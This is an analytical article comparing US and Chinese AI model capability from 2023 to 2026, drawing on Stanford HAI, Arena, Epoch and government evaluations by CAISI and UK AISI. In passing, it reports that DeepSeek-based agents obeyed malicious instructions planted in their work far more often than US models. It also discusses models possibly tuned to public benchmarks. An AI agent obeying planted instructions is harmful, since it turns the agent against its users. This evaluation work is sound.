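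The Trump and Biden administrations may also have differed less on AI than the comparison suggests. According to CSET, a witness who had worked on AI strategy under both Obama and Trump told Congress there were "more similarities than there are differences" between the two. If the same was true of Trump and Biden, the change of president would do little to explain a change in the US lead.

Finally, one would need to estimate what would have happened under different policies. That can't be observed, but it can be partly tested. For example, if American policy was the cause, the US should have lost ground to other countries as well as to China, and most of all in the areas the policy affected. The top-100 papers offer a little evidence of wider losses, since Australia went from two papers in 2023 to 14 in 2024. But a few international collaborations could equally explain that increase, and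 nobody has suggested which Biden policy would have reduced citations to American papers.

Dates alone can mislead about causes, as migration figures show. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, and 80% in the last year alone. This implies a fall of about 45% up to 2024 and a much steeper one in 2025, Trump's first year back in office. The timing suggests that Trump caused most of the decline, but establishing that would require separating the effect of his immigration policy from changes in hiring, pay abroad and data collection. Kratsios's comparison of 2020 with 2024 likewise requires separating the effect of policy from other changes.

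## Had the gap begun to close by 2024?

Chinese models gained a great deal on American ones during 2024, both on tests with fixed answers and in users' votes. Kratsios's claim that the gap "had begun to close significantly" is milder than the best-known report on the subject. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) listed among its main findings that the gap "closes". It compared the best models from the two countries on four common benchmarks:

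| Benchmark | What a model has to do | US lead, end of 2023 (percentage points) | US lead, end of 2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Answer college-level questions that combine text and images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Solve competition-level mathematics problems | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs that solve 164 set problems | 31.6 | 3.7 |

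The lead shrank by about 90% or more on three of the tests and by 40% on MMMU. Stanford HAI doesn't name the models behind these gaps, and the smallest, 0.3 points on MMLU, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. OpenAI's o1-preview set the MMLU record of 92.3% in September 2024, so a Chinese model would have needed 92.0%, and the report includes no Chinese score that high. The comparison may have left out OpenAI's reasoning models.

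### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Stanford HAI's other main evidence comes from Arena, a public website that launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and has no answer key. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who run the site, explain in *Chatbot Arena* how they turn the votes into ratings. A program looks for the set of ratings that best predicts who won each comparison. The formula has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a rival model in place of a benchmark. Arena reports the results on the scale that chess players use, where d is one model's rating minus the other's:

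share of users who prefer the first model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

In March 2026 the best US model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's index. Under the rating formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), that 39-point lead means the American model would get about 56 of every 100 votes that picked a winner between the two.

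Stanford HAI reported the same lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage has no meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. Arena's formula predicts users' preferences using only the difference between two ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would be 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the lead would be 8.4%. In both cases, users would prefer the American model 56% of the time, as they do now.

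The 2025 edition has the same flaw. It put the US lead on Arena at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70%, or 23 points (1,385 to 1,362), in February 2025. It doesn't give the scores for January 2024, but a 9.26% lead over any Chinese score between 1,100 and 1,200 is a little over 100 points. The table converts the leads from both editions into preferences.

| Date | Edition of the index | US lead in points | Users who prefer the US model |
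|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2026 | More than 300 | About 85% or more |
| January 2024 | 2025 | Just over 100 | About 65% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 23 | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 39 | 56% |

Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 scored above 1,300 and the best Chinese model scored below 1,000. This gap probably exaggerates the early US lead. The Chinese model at the start of Stanford HAI's chart is ChatGLM-6B, which had only six billion parameters, so China's strongest models may not have been on the site yet.

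The two editions differ on February 2025 because the later one uses ratings that Arena adjusts for style, such as the length of an answer. The adjustment also changes the top US model from one of Google's to OpenAI's o1. Stanford HAI writes at one point that DeepSeek briefly "surpassed" the top US systems that month, but its own figures put DeepSeek-R1 five points behind.

### Easy tests, leaked questions and users' taste

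The gap probably narrowed in part because scores were nearing the maximum. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and the record 18 months later was only six points higher, so US models had little room to extend their lead. On HumanEval, the top score had reached 100%. The US kept its largest lead on MMMU, where the best score was only 78.2%. But MMMU is the only one of the four benchmarks with images, so a Chinese weakness in vision could explain that lead equally well.

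Easier tests can understate the differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. Among models available at the end of 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 80.3%, a gap of more than four points. The real gap was probably larger. The 2025 edition put DeepSeek-R1 first on this test, with 84.0%, but its chart omitted the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. The 2026 edition gives o1 a score of 89.3%. By that figure, the US led by 13 points at the end of 2024.

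Coding is a counterexample. The hard section of BigCodeBench tests how well models write programs that use many existing software tools. OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 35.5%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 33.8%. People score 97%, so the models' scores weren't close because both were near the maximum. These results come from one date, so they are evidence of a small gap in coding but don't show how large the gap had been before.

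Public tests can also leak into training data. Anyone can download the questions in the four benchmarks, and a model that has seen the answers may score well without being able to solve new problems. Stanford HAI cites a study by the company Scale that found significant contamination on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Leakage raises scores in both countries, so it would make the gap falsely appear to narrow only if it helped Chinese models more, and did so to a greater extent in 2024 than in 2023. There is some reason to suspect this, since Chinese open-weight models do relatively worse on questions that testers keep private, as US government testers also found.

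Many of the scores come from the developers themselves, and Stanford HAI assumes that they are accurate. It also warns that developers' MMLU scores can differ by as much as five points from those of academic researchers. Three of the four gaps at the end of 2024 are smaller than that, so they can't show which country was ahead. The scores can still show that the US lead narrowed. If errors of this size had made the lead look five points too large on every test in 2023 and five points too small in 2024, the corrected lead would still have fallen from 12.5 to 5.3 points on MMLU, from 19.3 to 6.6 on MATH and from 26.6 to 8.7 on HumanEval. The narrowing would disappear only on MMMU.

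Arena avoids leaked questions because visitors write their own, but it measures what people like, and they may prefer a long, confident or well-formatted answer to a correct one. Chiang and colleagues did find that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. A bigger problem may be that most questions are too easy to separate two strong models. Conversations in the data Chiang and colleagues published averaged only 1.3 turns, so few can have involved long or difficult work. About 5% of the conversations were in Chinese and 77% in English, so Chinese developers get little credit for doing well in their own language.

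Large companies can also influence their ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Arena let a few developers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test models privately before choosing which to release. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions added about 100 points, more than the US lead at any date in the table since February 2025. The companies the paper names are American, so this practice would tend to make the US lead look larger than it was and is not a reason to doubt that the lead narrowed.

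Users' standards might also have changed over the period. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed. Users became harsher, with the share of "both are bad" votes rising from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024 on 14 pairs of models that met often in both years. But when users picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the study as at the start, so the shrinking US lead can't be explained by voters no longer noticing differences. Chen and colleagues also cite work showing that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first, so a five-point lead is best read as a tie.

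The evidence supports a large narrowing of the gap in 2024, but not equality by the end of the year. Users' preference for the best US model fell from about 65% to 53%, a drop that does not depend on answer keys or leaked questions, and the time lag reported by Epoch AI shortened over roughly the same period. The results on MMMU and MMLU-Pro contradict the claim in Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), a reprint of a report in Nature, that the US lead in model quality "has disappeared". They fit Kratsios's more cautious wording better.

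### DeepSeek and the words "by 2024"

The two releases that did most to persuade the public that China was catching up were DeepSeek-V3, which Stanford HAI dates to 27 December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained V3, an open-weight model, with far less computing power than leading developers were using. It trained R1, a reasoning model, by having it produce groups of answers and rewarding the ones that did best under preset rules. After R1's release, US technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value, as investors wondered whether cheaper training would hurt the companies they owned.

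DeepSeek's R1 came out too late to show that the gap had begun to close by 2024. The same is true of the most-quoted Arena figure, the 1.70% US lead, which dates from February 2025 and compares a US model with one of DeepSeek's. There is still a good case without R1. In Arena's January 2025 ranking, DeepSeek's V3 was seventh and another Chinese model, Step-2, was ninth. V3 was further behind in coding, where it trailed Google's best model by 52 points, which means users would have preferred Google's model about 57% of the time.

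Counting OpenAI's o3, which was still unreleased, would make the US lead at the end of 2024 look larger. The company said o3 solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. No other model in Stanford HAI's comparison had solved more than 2%, but the comparison included no Chinese models.

"By 2024" could also mean by the start of that year, and the evidence that the gap had begun to close by then is weaker. At the end of 2023, the US still led by 13.5 to 31.6 points on the four benchmarks, and Arena users preferred its best model about two times in three. The Arena lead had fallen since May 2023, but the Chinese model used for the May comparison was very small. Kratsios most likely meant the year as a whole, since he was contrasting it with 2020.

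### Eric Schmidt changes his mind

Opinions about the gap changed quickly in 2024. The clearest example is Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. After his first trip to China in three years, he estimated on his website that the country was two to three years behind. He repeated the estimate at a conference in Washington in May 2024, adding that such a lead "in my world is an eternity", according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*.

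By November, Eric Schmidt no longer believed that China was two to two and a half years behind. "I'm now wrong", he said of that estimate in a Bloomberg interview about his new book. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him saying that Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models in the previous couple of weeks. He named Alibaba's Qwen and another model that appears in the transcript as "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan.

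Accounts of his talk at Harvard on 18 November differ. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that he said the US was falling behind China, while Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) reports that he and Graham Allison agreed that the two countries "are close". The milder version fits better with what he said elsewhere. In an interview that ABC News posted on 15 December, he said China had caught up remarkably fast, and Fox Business reported that he meant in the previous six months.

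Schmidt's estimates are a poor measure of the gap. He had already treated China as a peer in his 2020 paper with Allison, so within four years he went from near equality to a gap of two or three years and back again. In May 2024, when he was still saying two or three years, the lag was about 14 months by Epoch AI's measure. However, he was right that the gap was closing, and he said so before DeepSeek released V3 or R1, so his change of mind wasn't a reaction to the excitement about them.

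## What US and British government tests found

By the time Kratsios testified in January 2026, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, had published two evaluations of Chinese models. Both found that these models trailed the best American ones, but neither measured whether the gap was growing or shrinking. In May 2026, CAISI put the lag at about eight months. In July, the British government's testers reported that the lag on hacking tasks was shorter and had shrunk since 2025.

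### The official evidence in January 2026

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025, as the AI Action Plan required. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the May 2025 update of R1, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance, and the best US model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and "cyber" (finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems).

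Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Some of the findings behind that announcement had little to do with ability, so they don't show how far behind DeepSeek was. For example, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, which is a good reason not to give such agents access to company email. The comparison was also slightly out of date when it appeared. *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, in Tom's Hardware, pointed out that DeepSeek had released V3.2 that same week.

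The second evaluation, published by CAISI on 12 December, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, the open-weight model Moonshot released on 6 November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. The US score is the better of GPT-5's and Opus 4's.

| Benchmark | Subject | Best US score | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
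|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge, multilingual | 87.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

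V3.1 was at least 30 points behind on both cyber tests but within eight points on four of the five tests of knowledge and mathematics. Averaged over all eight tests, the US lead was about 14 points over V3.1 and about nine over Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI measured both Chinese models against the same American ones, so the difference may overstate how quickly the gap was closing. The table omits Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released more than three weeks before the second evaluation came out.

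CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics, but CAISI's own scores don't quite support this. The new model's three largest gains were 14 points on CVE-Bench and about seven on each of the mathematics tests, although its Cybench score did not improve.

These reports are better evidence for the "very obvious lead" that Kratsios described to Webster than for his claim about the gap. Every model in them dates from 2025, so they provide no evidence of what changed between 2020 and 2024.

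The closest thing to official support for a narrowing US-China gap came from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, which has evaluated frontier models since November 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* concluded that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. But that figure came from outside data rather than the institute's own tests, and it did not compare China with the US.

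### From right and wrong answers to a lag in months

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, in April and published the results on 1 May. This time it combined the scores into one measure of ability, using item response theory, an exam-scoring method closely related to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index works with scores for whole benchmarks and gives each benchmark its own slope, while CAISI's version works with single tasks and has no slopes:

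chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. As with the index, a program looks for the values that best fit the results. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. The fit for V4 used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

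The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. If the formula fits, one number can describe the gap between two models on both easy and hard tasks.

CAISI scales its ability scores so that a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a task. A later CAISI report uses 400 points for ten times the odds, which is the same scale apart from rounding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, 460 points more than V4's 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore 12.5 times V4's under the first definition (3^(460/200)) and 14.1 times under the second (10^(460/400)).

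GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 60% of the time on a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 has less room to improve and should succeed 99% of the time. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. Even if V4 were at the top of its range and GPT-5.5 at the bottom, the gap would be about 400 points.

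The ratio is smaller when calculated from scores on a whole benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 46%, which is only about four times the odds. One reason is that benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 has a 50% chance on each task in half of a test and a 1% chance on each task in the other half. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance on those in the first half and a 12% chance on those in the second. The average scores would be 25.5% for V4 and 53% for GPT-5.5, which is only about three times the odds.

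To express V4's result as a time lag, CAISI identified the US model that V4 most resembled, GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The trend lines CAISI drew through each country's best models were also roughly eight months apart. However, more than half of the 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 had appeared very recently. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about two months old, scored 999, which was 199 points higher than V4. GPT-5.5, released in the same month as V4, scored 261 points higher than Opus 4.6.

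The same procedure gives a lag of about two months when applied to DeepSeek's own test results. V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on those tests, and both models were about two months old. CAISI chose different tests, on which V4 matched a US model six months older, so the lag it estimated was six months longer.

DeepSeek's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, estimated that V4 trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months", a longer lag than the two-month figure. The report put V4 ahead of GPT-5.2 but slightly behind GPT-5.4. In *DeepSeek V4*, the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk judged that the model felt further behind than DeepSeek's estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* said V4 was not evidence that Chinese companies were narrowing the gap. A steady lag of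 about eight months would also fit Kratsios's offhand remark that the Chinese were running "just as fast".

### Were the held-out tests fair?

Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI used to test V4 were held-out rather than public. PortBench, which CAISI built, asks a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a set of puzzles that the benchmark's owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, shows to only a limited number of outsiders. The table gives the percentage scores, with a smaller US model, GPT-5.4 mini, for comparison.

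| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 93 | 96 | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 90 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99 | 92 | 96 | 3 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79 | 74 | 74 | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 87 | 90 | 6 |
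| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 73 | 74 | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Held-out | 79 | – | 46 | 33 |
| PortBench (software) | Held-out | 78 | 41 | 44 | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 71 | 32 | 32 | 39 |

V4 was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six public tests and more than 30 points behind on both held-out ones. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, but the largest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of difficult hacking challenges that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes as public.

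GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4 on both software tests, dropping from 73% on SWE-Bench Verified to 41% on PortBench, while V4 dropped from 74% to 44%. If leaked questions explain V4's drop, they should explain the American model's too. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from middling ones. These results can't show how much of V4's lag on the held-out tests is because the questions are secret and how much is because they are harder.

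One objection is that a US agency found US models to be best on tests that nobody else can check. A fault in PortBench, or in the way CAISI ran it, could count against Chinese models without any outsider noticing. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on results. That would rule out picking flattering tests afterward, but the tests or their weights might still favor one side. CAISI gave each of five subjects equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, had as much influence as the three mathematics contests combined.

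The objection is strongest for PortBench, which only CAISI can run. Large gaps would remain without it on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a private foundation, and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, although CAISI estimated V4's score there from a subset of the tasks. CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers it controlled, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced the developer's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so poor configuration probably doesn't explain the low scores elsewhere. A Chinese agency with its own private tests might still have reached a different figure, and such a figure would be useful for comparison.

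Chinese models gained on US models more clearly in price than in ability. In September 2025, CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. By May 2026, V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### British tests of hacking ability

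In July 2026, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested V4 and GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese developer Z.ai had released in June, against closed American models. It found the two models four to seven months behind on cyber. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

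The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The easiest were for people with little security experience. The hardest, of which there were only eight, usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

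The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

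V4 did worse on this range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. V4 therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this range, so the headline estimate of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better than V4. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack defenders who could notice the attack and respond, so success on them doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

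UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of each one. It also warns against applying the results beyond cyber.

### One gap narrows while another holds steady

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months differ partly because the agencies measured different things. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber alone, it also found the model level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Across all subjects, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

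CAISI's scores show how the cyber lag could shrink without much change elsewhere. Between V4 in April and GLM-5.2 in June, the Chinese score on CTF-Archive-Diamond rose from an estimated 32% to 39%. On the seven other benchmarks that CAISI gave both models, the score changed by about two points or less, and on PortBench it fell from 43.8% to 41.7%. An average over several subjects would therefore dilute the progress between the two models, most of which would show up on a hacking-only test. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but Opus 4.6 had scored 60% on PortBench.

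UK AISI could compare its 2026 results with its own from 2025, but CAISI's two 2025 evaluations reported scores without estimating a lag in months. CAISI therefore has no earlier figure to compare with its estimate that the US tends to lead by roughly eight months. That estimate relies on trend lines, which smooth out the effect of any single model.

The British baseline, too, may include non-Chinese models, since UK AISI compared open models with closed ones and did not name those it tested in 2025. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss that year, and it did better than DeepSeek V3.1 on CAISI's two cyber tests. If UK AISI's 2025 results included gpt-oss, Chinese models alone may have trailed by more than six to ten months, and would since have caught up by more than the British figures suggest.

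A time lag can also shrink while the leader's advantage in capability grows, as happened on the Epoch Capabilities Index between May 2024 and January 2026. Something similar happened in cyber in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded, but GLM-5.2's four-month lag is measured against models from February, before those jumps. UK AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

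The two agencies have since run joint tests, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In November 2026 Epoch AI published its own estimate for cyber, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which combines several benchmarks. It puts the best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That is at the upper end of the British range from July, so the narrowing in cyber may already have stopped, although some of the difference could come from Epoch AI's choice of tests.

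## Kimi K3 and the size of the gap at the end of 2026

The US lead that Kratsios had called "very obvious" had shrunk by the time the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, six months after his testimony. Some American commentators concluded that the lead was gone, but K3 was still five to seven weeks behind US models on one popular index and about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). US developers released much stronger models that autumn, and by early December the best Chinese open-weight model was at a level a US model had reached three months earlier.

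### The claim that China had caught up

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On the day of the release, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that China "appears to be rapidly erasing America's lead". A second article, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, said outright that the lead was "gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that the usual estimate of six to eight months was out of date and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks".

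The rankings behind these claims came from Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Moonshot also published its own results on 35 benchmarks. The table compares K3 with three recent US models, using release dates from scaling01.

| US model | Released | Age at K3's release | Arena | Intelligence Index | Moonshot's 35 benchmarks |
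|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 49 days | K3 ahead (general text) | K3 ahead | K3 ahead on 30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 37 days | K3 ahead (front-end code) | K3 behind | K3 ahead on 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7 days | K3 ahead (front-end code) | K3 behind | K3 ahead on 19 |

K3's best result was in front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. It scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder noted that K3 was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking. By Arena's usual formula, a 48-point lead means that users would prefer K3 to Fable 5 about 57% of the time. K3 also cost less, averaging $0.95 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China.

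Fedasiuk's "weeks" is accurate for the Intelligence Index, where K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and so lagged by between 37 and 49 days. Nobody could get the same answer from the ECI.

### Harder tests of K3

By scaling01's count, 58% of the Intelligence Index consisted of tasks for AI agents and short coding problems, and K3 was strong at both. Moonshot's own list was similarly weighted, with 24 of its 35 benchmarks testing vision or agents and none testing cyber skills or serious mathematics.

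K3 did much worse on difficult mathematics. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. A model at 90% has about 14 times K3's odds of solving one of these problems.

Scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, from the first available results, including those from FrontierMath. That score put K3 between two US models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. Scaling01's earlier prediction, based on K3's Intelligence Index score, was 158.3, almost three points too high.

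Even on these figures, K3 narrowed the gap. It was about 4.5 points behind Fable 5, which had an ECI score of 160, whereas the best Chinese model was 8.6 points behind the best US model when Kratsios testified. (GPT-5.6 Sol may have scored higher than Fable 5, which would make the gap larger.) K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, as thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3*. The best Chinese score had risen by nine points since DeepSeek-V3.2, while the best US score rose by only about five between GPT-5.2 Pro and Fable 5. The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026 largely because US companies' released models improved more slowly than usual.

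The British and American governments' testers published a joint assessment of K3 a week after its release. UK AISI and CAISI tested only its hacking ability, and found it far below the best US models on both of their tests:

| Test | Best US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Score on a test of exploiting known software flaws | 76% | 32% | 24% |

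The second test has 41 tasks, each with several levels of success. The best US models reached the most serious level on an average of 20 tasks, while K3 reached it on none. The US score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest US models finished it six and seven times. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would finish at most once in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in unfinished attempts.

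UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary and listed several limits. K3's hosting restricted which tests they could run, so its overall cyber score relies on one benchmark and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. The simulated network was the one UK AISI had used in its July study, with no defenders and a built-in attack path. The testers also switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what those models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

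The assessment refutes the broad claim that China had caught up in frontier AI, since hacking is one of the abilities governments care about most. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that K3 was level with US models at front-end coding, and it doesn't estimate how long the lag is. The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weaker at hacking because it learned from the answers of Anthropic's models, which refuse most advanced hacking requests, but that explanation depends on disputed claims about how Moonshot trained K3.

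### K3.1 Pro and a change of tests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 47 days after K3, and it immediately took first place on the Intelligence Index with a score of 66, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It has the same base as K3, but according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot gave it far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects, rewarding the model for good results on practice tasks.

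K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, second to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Fable 5.1's score had fallen since September because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, not because the model became worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) said version 4.2 added harder tasks and gave more weight to held-out questions "to prevent gaming".

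Four days after K3.1 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests in its index again, basing 60% of version 5 on private questions or answers. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46. Its gap with the top model therefore grew from three points to 12 in less than a week, although no new model had come out.

Moonshot may have tuned K3.1 Pro to the old tests, but version 5 is also harder, and, as with CAISI's private software test, the effects of secrecy and difficulty are hard to separate. K3.1 Pro kept the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Artificial Analysis measured 67%, slightly better than the 65.7% Moonshot had reported, so Moonshot had not inflated that result. The model was weakest in research and specialist knowledge. It scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6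 Astra, and 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.

K3.1 Pro was also some way from the top of Agent Arena, which rates models by how users respond while an AI agent does their actual work, for example by praising or correcting it. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model there but 13th overall, after more than 17,500 sessions.

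### Where the two countries stood in December

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The table gives the leading scores on three indexes. The Progress Index is a separate scale that Artificial Analysis introduced in October for comparing models over time.

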